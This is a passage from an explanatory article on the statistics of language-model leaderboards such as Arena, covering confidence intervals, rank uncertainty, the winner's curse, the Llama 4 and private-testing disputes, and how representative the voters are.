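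Repeated prompts cause the same problem. If many visitors try the same riddle, their votes mostly measure how the models handle that riddle. Miller found that clustering also matters in ordinary benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. On MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, it was nearly twice as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

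The method in *Chatbot Arena* does not adjust for repeat voters. The votes also depend on one another because earlier results influence which pairs of models visitors compare. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops intervals that account for this dependence, including for rankings that combine human and AI votes.

### Testing two models on the same prompts

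Shared prompts can also make a comparison more precise. Suppose graders mark two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts, and A passes 800 while B passes 770. Treating these as separate samples gives a difference of 3 ± 3.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Now suppose both models passed 717 prompts, A alone passed 83 and B alone passed 53. Only the 136 prompts that one model passed and the other failed help show which is better, and analysing the difference prompt by prompt gives 3 ± 2.3 points.

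Miller calls this paired analysis a "free" gain in precision. In general,

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B,

and the covariance is positive when both models find the same prompts hard. Miller's worked example with a correlation of 0.5 reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but the formula gives a cut of one half. When the prompts also come in groups, the analyst can apply the clustered formula to the differences.

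A vote between two responses to one prompt is already a paired comparison, so the advice applies mainly to graded tests and to AI judges that score responses separately. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extended the method to more than two models and tried it on six models that answered the same 1,497 questions. He concluded that claims about which model ranks higher are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

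### Arena's rank spread

In November 2025, LMArena began showing a rank spread beside each model's position. For a model M,

best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit,

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above M's lower limit.

Arena describes a model's best rank as an optimistic case, in which that model is at the top of its interval and every other model is at the bottom of its own. The worst rank reverses these positions. *Chatbot Arena* had used only the optimistic formula, which could give several models first place. The newer display gives each model its own position and shows the uncertainty as the spread between its best and worst ranks.

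| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1,530 | 1,520 to 1,540 | 1 to 2 |
| E | 1,520 | 1,515 to 1,525 | 1 to 3 |
| F | 1,513 | 1,509 to 1,517 | 2 to 3 |

Arena also says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is misleading. In the table, the spreads of D and F overlap because each could be second, but they could not both be second at the same time, because D's whole interval lies above F's.

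### Intervals that cover every rank at once

A model's rank depends on every other model's score, so one bad interval can make several ranks wrong. With 427 models and 95% intervals, about 21 intervals will miss the true score on average. *Chatbot Arena* therefore based its ranks on wider, simultaneous intervals, designed to contain all the true scores 95% of the time. Arena's current spreads probably don't have this protection, because the ±10 on Gemini 4 Carbon's score is what the formula gives for one model alone. However, requiring two models' intervals not to overlap is a stricter test than requiring the interval for the difference between their scores to exclude zero. If the two intervals are independent and equally wide, the overlap test wrongly separates equal models about 0.6% of the time instead of 5%. Comparing many models makes errors more likely and the stricter test makes them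 less likely, so the spread has no exact error rate.

A better method is to compute a confidence interval for the difference in score between every pair of models. The analyst makes the intervals wide enough that, at the chosen confidence level, all of them contain the true differences at once, and counts a pair as settled if its interval excludes zero. A model's best possible rank is then one plus the number of models settled as better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number settled as worse.

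The three-model example has three differences between models. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of an error in any of them to at most 5% by allowing each a third of that, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39 standard errors. A's lead over B and B's lead over C are then both 72 ± 70, and A's lead over C is 145 ± 72. All three intervals exclude zero, the first two only just, so the data support the full order A, B, C. Rank spreads built from the separate scores, with C as the reference, would have left A and B tied.

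The more models are compared, the more votes it takes to separate any two of them. For all 90,951 pairs on Arena's text list, the multiplier is 5.0, and separating two models 10 points apart takes about 41,000 direct votes instead of 9,500. Someone interested in a single model needs only its 426 comparisons, with a multiplier of 3.85. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the result a marginal set, as opposed to a simultaneous one. The marginal set is enough for a company checking the rank of a model it chose in advance. But Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, warn that it isn't enough for people who pick a model after seeing the ranking. This includes a buyer who looks up whichever model is first, who also faces the winner's curse.

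Neuhof and Benjamini use the Holm procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni because it relaxes the threshold after each significant comparison. They also tested bootstrap intervals for ranks, which covered the true ranks in only 66% of simulated cases with tied models, compared with 98% for their own method. When two models are equal, one leads by chance in the original data, and resampling those data tends to reproduce that lead.

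Another way to make the correction less conservative is to account for the correlation between the differences. A's leads over B and C both depend on A's votes, so Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, simulate the correlated errors together and share information between related tasks. For each task, their method classifies a model as in the top group, outside it or unresolved. On Arena data for 30 models in ten categories, it left fewer models unresolved than fitting each task separately did.

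### Checking the ranking repeatedly

Standard intervals are valid only if someone fixes the number of votes in advance and checks the ranking once. Arena updates its leaderboard as votes arrive, and a company can announce first place on the day its model takes the lead. Each extra check is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked standard rank intervals 200 times during each run. The intervals should have been wrong in 5% of runs, but they were wrong at least once in 30% to 51%.

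An anytime-valid interval keeps its error rate no matter how often people check the results or when they stop collecting votes. Many methods for computing such intervals work like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes 20% of their money on A before each vote, so a win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that A is better, no matter how often anyone checked the balance.

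After 60 wins in 100 votes, the gambler has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 units. The ordinary interval for these votes just excluded a tie, but the bet has not reached its target of 20 units. If A keeps winning 60% of votes, the gambler passes that target after about 150 votes. The bet needs the extra 50 votes because it allows the results to be checked at any time. In practice, the method averages over several stake sizes because the best stake depends on A's true win rate.

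Limiting the chance of any error across all ranks requires stronger evidence for each pair. Khosravi and Huo describe Gu and colleagues' method for Arena-style votes, which divides the error rate by the number of ordered pairs. For 427 models, the gambler would need about 3.6 million units. Because winnings compound, a pair with a steady 60% win rate needs only about 750 votes, five times as many as if it were the only pair tested. Khosravi and Huo's own method applies to benchmarks where every model answers the same questions. It tests whole orderings of the models, which lets it settle some pairs sooner. At a planned halfway check, it had settled about as many pairs as the best standard method.

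### What happens when a few votes are removed?

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, by Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick, tests a different kind of stability by estimating how many votes someone would have to remove to change the top model if they could choose which ones. Trying every combination is impossible, so Huang and colleagues estimate each vote's influence from the slope and curvature of the function used to fit the ranking, remove the votes that help the leader most, and refit the ranking to check whether the leader changes. The refit confirms any change they report, but the method can miss a small set of votes that matter only in combination.

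Removing just two votes (0.003%) from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the removed votes were losses by one of them, GPT-4-0125-preview, to much weaker models. The paper is inconsistent about which version originally came first, but removing a model's losses can only raise its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved from second to first.

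Upsets like these have the most influence because they are furthest from the prediction. Suppose a leading model has 4,000 votes and wins about 70% of them, which gives a curvature of about 840. Removing a loss in a contest it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by 0.95/840 in log-odds, or about 0.2 points. Removing two such votes can therefore overturn a lead of about 0.4 points, while the sampling error on the model's score would be about ±12 points.

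Huang and colleagues applied the same test to other arenas and to sports. They also repeated it for rankings based on bootstrap intervals, where several models can share first place and any change to that group counts as a change in the ranking.

| Data | Removed to change the top score | Removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
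| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 (0.02%) | not tested |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| Arena, web pages | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Broderick as suggesting that the Arena voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. An AI model that reviewed the responses also predicted that most people would have preferred GPT-4's. Voter error is possible, but the method searches for upsets, so it would find unusual votes even if every voter had been careful. Basketball results can't be misclicks, and removing 17 games still changed the top team. Both datasets have a close contest at the top, which helps to explain why the leader changed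 in each.

Other results in the paper support this explanation. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving the second-placed model, the number of votes needed to change the leader rose from 2 to 38. Without the second- to fifth-placed models, it was 63. They suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also had only six models, so a larger gap at the top could explain its stability just as well.

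A ranking's sensitivity to deliberately deleted votes is different from its sampling error. If A wins 5,150 of 10,000 votes against B, its lead is three standard errors, which is strong evidence that A is better, but removing 301 of A's wins, about 3% of the votes, puts B ahead. If A instead wins 501,500 of a million votes, its lead is again three standard errors, but removing about 0.3% of the votes, all of them A's wins, reverses it. The share of votes needed to reverse the ranking depends only on the size of the lead, whereas the strength of the evidence also depends on the number of votes, so a very large survey can reliably detect a lead that removing a tiny share of votes would reverse.

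Sampling error describes the effect of losing votes at random, which Huang and colleagues also tested. In each of 100 runs, they removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575. The leader stayed the same in 77 runs. In every other dataset, it never changed. Targeted deletion is more useful for finding out whether a result depends on a few votes from one person or one odd prompt. An interval that treats votes as independent would not show this.

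An ordinary confidence interval for the difference between the two GPT-4 versions would already have shown that the votes couldn't establish which was better. In the bootstrap rankings, removing 29 votes added another model to the group in first place. This seems to be a stronger challenge because those rankings allow for sampling error, but any rule with a cut-off will have some model close to it, and a few votes can move that model across.

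A lead of 0.4 points means a win rate of 50.06%, so a buyer who picked the wrong GPT-4 version would hardly notice. The buyer could reasonably choose on price or safety tests instead. The top model's developer has more to gain from those two votes because it can advertise first place.

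## What happens when only the best result is reported?

A developer that advertises first place is reporting the highest of many scores, and the highest score tends to be too high. Every score includes some good or bad luck, and a model with good luck is more likely to finish first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

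### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model, which differ in their final training but are all equally good, with a true score of 1,500. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, roughly what 4,800 decisive votes would give. Some variants will score above 1,500 and some below, and the best of the 27 will average about 1,510. For *n* equally good variants with independent errors,

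average overstatement of the best score = standard error × *c*(*n*),

where *c*(*n*) is the average of the highest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws it is almost exactly 2.

| Variants tested | Average overstatement | Chance that the best variant's 95% interval lies wholly above its true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 5% |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 12% |
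| 10 | 7.7 points | 22% |
| 27 | 10.0 points | 49% |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 92% |

An ordinary interval fails here because the developer picked the variant for its high score, and the interval's formula does not account for that choice. The interval would work as intended for any variant the developer had picked in advance.

Part of the winner's lead is real if the variants' true scores differ. For example, if those scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the measurement error, the best measured score will average about 14 points above the family's average, and about half of that lead will be luck.

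A score based only on votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant has no winner's curse. Combining those votes with the earlier ones leaves some of the bias, in proportion to the earlier votes' share of the total. For example, adding 4,800 new votes to 4,800 earlier ones would cut a 10-point overstatement to 5 points.

### The winner among listed models

The same thing happens on any public leaderboard, even if every developer submits only one model. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on fixed tests, and repeatedly resampled the prompts. The top-scoring model was truly the best in only 0% to 58% of cases.

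The study recommends reporting a set of plausible winners instead of one. Its method, Multiple Comparisons with the Best, compares each model with the best of the others and drops it only if it is worse by more than a margin. The analyst calculates this margin by resampling the prompts, keeping all the models' results on each prompt together, and makes it wide enough for all the comparisons at once. The set should contain the truly best model at least 95% of the time. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, the margin would be about 56 points, so A's 72-point lead over B would leave A as the only plausible winner. On the leaderboard tasks, the sets contained 8 to 35 models. A simulation of Arena's votes also produced unstable winners.

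If 20 models were almost equally good, the top-ranked model would actually be the best about one time in 20. A buyer who chose it would still get a model almost as good as the best one, but would overestimate its quality because of its reported score.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that overstatement on 14 graded benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from real software projects. In February 2026 its leaderboard listed 173 systems, and two tied for first place with 79.2%. The estimated overstatement was 0.9 percentage points, and correcting for it lowers both scores to 78.3%.

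The correction uses a version of the bootstrap that draws only 268 tasks each time instead of 500 and ranks all the systems on them. The winner's score on these tasks will usually be higher than its score on all 500. The estimate is

overstatement = √(268/500) × the average excess over 5,000 such draws.

Smaller resamples are noisier, so a lucky lead in the original data is less likely to appear again in them. The square root rescales the result to the size of the full test.

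To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over 200 splits per benchmark and then across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was 2.38 points too high. The correction reduced that to 0.73. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction cut the error from 1.41 points to 0.21. These simulations suggest that 0.9 points might be a little low for the real leaderboard, and a robustness check in the same paper gives 1.12.

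Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was on a test of only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks, as it does with random error.

SWE-bench Verified's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven are doubtful evidence of progress, although the comparison is rough because selection had also raised the previous leader's score. The same resamples put 13 systems in the top group.

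This correction needs the scores of every model that competed, so it can't account for models that a developer tested but never listed. It also can't account for a developer tuning its system on the benchmark itself. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tuning problem by freezing the shortlist of candidates once the search is over, then repeatedly splitting the test items, using one part to select the winner and another to measure its performance.

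### Llama 4 on Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But this was not the version people could download. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

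LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's responses in them were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In LMArena's test of the downloadable version, that version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

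heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Meta had not explained, however, that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants on Arena in March 2025, the month before the release, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. The paper draws on about 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private variants, the researchers collected a sample of comparisons from the site and recorded the models' answers about their identity.

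Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on Arena, and they acknowledge this interest. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference.

Singh and colleagues argue that developers could test many variants, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. LMArena disputed this and several other findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They disagree most sharply about how much a developer gains. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the strategy and reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

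If LMArena meant 3,000 votes per variant, the formula above supports its figure. With 35% of the votes tied, the standard error would be about 5.1 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 11.5 points too high. Luck alone could add 100 points with 10 variants only if each had about 30 votes, so a gain that large would have to come mainly from real differences between the variants.

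LMArena sees nothing wrong with such a gain, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. LMArena is right that the chosen variant would then deserve most of its score, at least as a measure of what Arena's voters prefer. But a ranking that compares one company's best of 27 attempts with another's only attempt is a poor guide to which company generally makes better models.

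LMArena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company can choose which variant to release after seeing the scores. The public never learns how the other variants scored.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, since each score had a margin of about ±21 points. Even so, a developer that publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average from noise alone. In a second test, two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably real.

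Singh and colleagues and LMArena also disagree about who knew about private testing. Singh and colleagues call it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and say they learned of it only when they asked LMArena about their own model in November 2024. LMArena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. Some of the Cohere tests were part of Singh and colleagues' experiments. LMArena also promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

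### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena's visitors send to that model. Testing more variants therefore gives the developer more prompts, as well as more chances of a high score. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers whose models run on another company's servers could ask LMArena for only 20% of the data involving their models.

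Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They estimate that 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and another 41 that were fully open source received 8.9%. LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since LMArena counts both groups as open and the paper's figures for the two add up to 38.6%.

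The researchers also found that the most frequently shown OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from the small developer Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This may well improve the site, but it also gives leading developers more data that can help them stay ahead.

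The paper also reports that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though LMArena listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 88% of models with downloadable weights and 80% of proprietary ones, a smaller gap than the complaint about unfair removal might suggest. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the data help by training three copies of a small Cohere model with the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. They compared the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

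| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Arena. That objection is fair as far as the size of the gain is concerned. But the prompts came from Arena's visitors, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so Arena data would probably give some advantage on Arena itself.

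Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, in which a model gets better at one test without getting better in general. MMLU can show that the training did not add general knowledge, but it doesn't measure how well a model handles open-ended requests. Training on Arena data might improve that skill for many kinds of users. Testing the model on open-ended prompts from a different group of people would help settle whether it overfit.

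### Arena's current rules

Arena still allows private testing. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can test several variants of an unreleased model, each with its own anonymous label. A test runs until the score stabilises or the developer withdraws the model. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the model from the site. If a model is already public, however, Arena will not stop a test once it has started, and it publishes the score when the test is complete.

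If a company releases a model that it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. In 2025 LMArena planned to use this label only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers any model tested before release but does not specify a number of votes. It is also unclear whether the old votes still count towards the score. If they do, the score of a model with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones would still be overstated by 60% of the original amount.

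Other rules address what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants Arena to list a score for an early release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and must publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs. In its April 2026 policy, Arena added a requirement that the release be available worldwide.

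Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, but it has not adopted the two recommendations from Singh and colleagues that would do most to reveal selection. These were to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and to publish every variant's score permanently. Arena limits testing only by its capacity and keeps private test results confidential.

### How much hidden selection can a lead withstand?

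Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tested, so they can't calculate the overstatement directly. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, instead work out how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing.

The size of the overstatement depends on how similar the variants are. On a fixed test, they all face the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.56, the best of the 27 variants in the first example would score 6.6 points too high instead of 10. On Arena, different visitors judge each variant on different prompts, so the errors are probably closer to independent and the overstatement larger.

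Suppose a developer has *k* variants, all exactly as good as a competitor's model. The chance that the best of them leads by more than *m* is

1 − Φ((*m* − *G*)/*s*)^*k*, averaged over *G*,

where *G* is the luck that all the variants' leads share, *s* is the standard deviation of each variant's separate luck, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below *x*. Raising Φ to the power *k* gives the chance that every variant stays below *m*. A lead passes the test if this formula gives it at most a 5% chance. The table shows the lead that 27 hidden variants would require if each variant's score had a correlation of 0.5 with the competitor's. The last column applies these thresholds to a lead with a standard error of 7 points.

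| Hidden variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Lead needed, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 11.5 |
| 27, with a correlation of 0.86 | 2.31 | 16.2 |
| 27, with a correlation of 0.56 | 2.68 | 18.8 |
| 27, with a correlation of 0.42 | 2.77 | 19.4 |
| 27, with any correlation (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 20.3 |

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 claims from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, each stating that one model was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three passed the test, even assuming no hidden variants. Hidden selection could change the verdict on very few of these claims, because sampling error alone had already made the rest unconvincing. This doesn't mean that the whole ranking was noise, since neighbouring models are the hardest to separate.

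The first-placed model led by 2.61 standard errors. In the simplest calculation, its lead held up with 13 to 17 hidden variants at correlations of 0.42 to 0.56, but not with 27. To hold up with 27, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. The third-placed model's lead did not hold up even with three variants. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model led by 3.01 standard errors, and its lead held up with 27 variants under every adjustment in the main analysis.

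The correlation is hard to determine even when researchers have all the variants. In one family that Yang and Chen trained, the correlation between two variants' results on individual questions was typically about 0.90, but the correlation between their overall scores was 0.46. The overall score gave two tests equal weight. The smaller test, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of the random error, and the variants' results agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in the larger test instead of single questions, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92. An auditor therefore has to decide what would change if the test were repeated before choosing a correlation.

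The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores, so it doesn't cover a developer that uses each private result to design the next variant. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they chose them, though they note that a declared number doesn't prove that the developer followed this procedure. Such records also wouldn't stop people from casting dishonest votes to raise a model's rank.

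A separate round of votes avoids most of these difficulties. If a developer commits to one model and Arena then scores it on 3,000 new votes, ignoring the earlier ones, the standard error will be about 5 or 6 points. Lucky results in private testing will no longer inflate the score, however many variants the developer tried.

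## Whose preferences do the votes measure?

A new round of votes can remove the luck from a chosen variant's score, but the score will still be an average over the voters and the prompts they wrote. Suppose groups X and Y each cast half the votes in a comparison of models A and B.

| Voters | A's win rate if the groups disagree | A's win rate if nobody has a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Group X | 80% | 50% |
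| Group Y | 20% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

The models tie overall in both columns. If nobody has a preference, a buyer can choose the cheaper model. If the groups disagree, the tie describes neither group, and either model will disappoint half of the users. Collecting 10,000 votes would narrow the interval to 49–51% in both columns without showing which column describes the users. The tie also depends on who votes. If group X cast 70% of the votes, A would win 62% and lead by 85 points, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

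### Volunteers and recruited panels

Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers who found the site themselves. Their votes are good evidence of what Arena's visitors like, but Arena's operators can't easily tell how those visitors differ from everyone else.

Researchers can recruit voters instead. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study that paid 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants, so they have an interest in arguing for recruited panels. The study recruited similar numbers from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Participants picked their own topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then chose an overall winner and compared the models on four narrower qualities, with ties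 allowed.

Fitting 22 separate rankings would leave only about five to seven comparisons per pair of models in each group. HUMAINE therefore uses a hierarchical model, which fits all the groups together. Each AI model has a general score, plus an adjustment for each group. For a particular voter,

A's lead over B = (*a* − *b*) + (1/√3) × (A's adjustments − B's adjustments),

where *a* and *b* are the general scores, and each model's adjustments are the sum of those for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. The factor 1/√3 keeps three adjustments combined on the same scale as one. A version of Davidson's formula then turns the lead into probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie.

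The hierarchical model also estimates how much preferences typically vary between groups, and uses this to shrink adjustments that rest on little evidence. Suppose age adjustments are typically about 20 points, and the votes of people over 55 suggest an adjustment of 40 points for A, with a standard error of 30. The estimate becomes

40 × 20²/(20² + 30²) ≈ 12 points.

Four times as many votes would halve the standard error and raise the estimate to about 26 points.

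Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Chance probably explains some of these shifts, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity.

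Prolific's *HUMAINE*, which covers an earlier stage of the study, concluded that group differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. That is a fair description of Gemini's position, but not of Magistral's.

Participants called 65% of comparisons a tie on "trust, ethics and safety", but only 10% a tie overall. An ordinary chat about sport or cooking gives a model few opportunities to behave unsafely. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing these qualities in scenarios designed to bring them out.

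Paying people doesn't fully remove self-selection, because a panel contains only people who sign up for online studies. People may also ask different questions when they are paid to chat. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, avoids the second problem by collecting votes while people use its chat application for their own purposes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains that the application occasionally offers a user a second response to compare with the first. The application's users are Scale's contributors, who get free access to leading models. Voting is voluntary and unpaid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025).

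In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) promises "representative rankings from a global user base" covering more than 100 countries. The technical report shows that the voters are international but not typical of the public. Of Showdown's users, 88.6% have a college degree and only 7.4% are 55 or older.

Gu also reports different leaders for different groups. Gemini joined ChatGPT and Claude in first place in Africa and Oceania, and among users over 50. However, Showdown ranks a model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so smaller groups produce more ties. Africa and Oceania have the fewest users of any continent, and few users are over 50, so Gemini may have shared first place in these groups because there were too few votes to separate it from the others. The result for older users is more believable, because HUMAINE also found that Gemini did better among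 older users.

Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, tested whether knowing voters' professions helped to predict 108,176 Showdown votes. If profession made no difference, their test statistic would average 209. It was 393, and still 305 after they accounted for the topic of the prompt. This is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference is small. For closely matched models, these figures imply that profession typically changes the predicted win rate by about 2 percentage points, or 1.5 after accounting for topic. The test treats votes as independent, so repeat voters may explain part of the result.

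### Reweighting the voters

If a panel has too few older people, an analyst can give their votes more weight. Poststratification estimates the win rate in each group, then averages the groups by their share of the target population instead of their share of the votes:

target win rate = sum over groups of (group's share of the target population × win rate in that group).

The example below uses Showdown's actual mix of ages, with an invented target population and invented win rates.

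| Age | Share of voters | Share of target population | A's win rate over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 58.2% | 30% | 60% |
| 35–54 | 34.4% | 35% | 50% |
| 55 and over | 7.4% | 35% | 40% |

A wins 55.1% of the raw votes but 49.5% after reweighting. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 votes, each of the 74 from the oldest group counts almost five times as much as before, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 4.5 points. The reweighted estimate is about as precise as a simple count of 470 votes.

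HUMAINE weights the adjustments in its hierarchical model by population shares. Petrova and colleagues describe all these shares as census data, but neither country's census asks about political affiliation, so the political shares must have another source.

Poststratification assumes that the people who voted have the same preferences as the rest of their group. If most people over 55 never join online panels, and they would choose A only 30% of the time, the reweighted figure in the example would be about 3.5 points too high. More votes from the same panel wouldn't reveal the error. The method also can't correct for a group that cast no votes or a trait that nobody recorded. HUMAINE, for example, did not use education or income. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the only clue to a voter's background in Arena's public data is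 the language of the prompt.

Reweighting the votes also requires choosing a target population. The national population would be a poor target for a company whose customers are mostly students. If two groups want opposite things, reweighting changes the average but still hides the disagreement.

### Different prompts, different rankings

Analysts can treat prompts in the same way. A law firm could weight legal prompts by their share of its work if it had enough votes on them. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* gives each model a basic score plus an adjustment for each tag on the prompt, such as code or creativity. The table shows estimated ranks for four of the ten models in the study, with 95% intervals in brackets. Each column is for prompts with only that tag.

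| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
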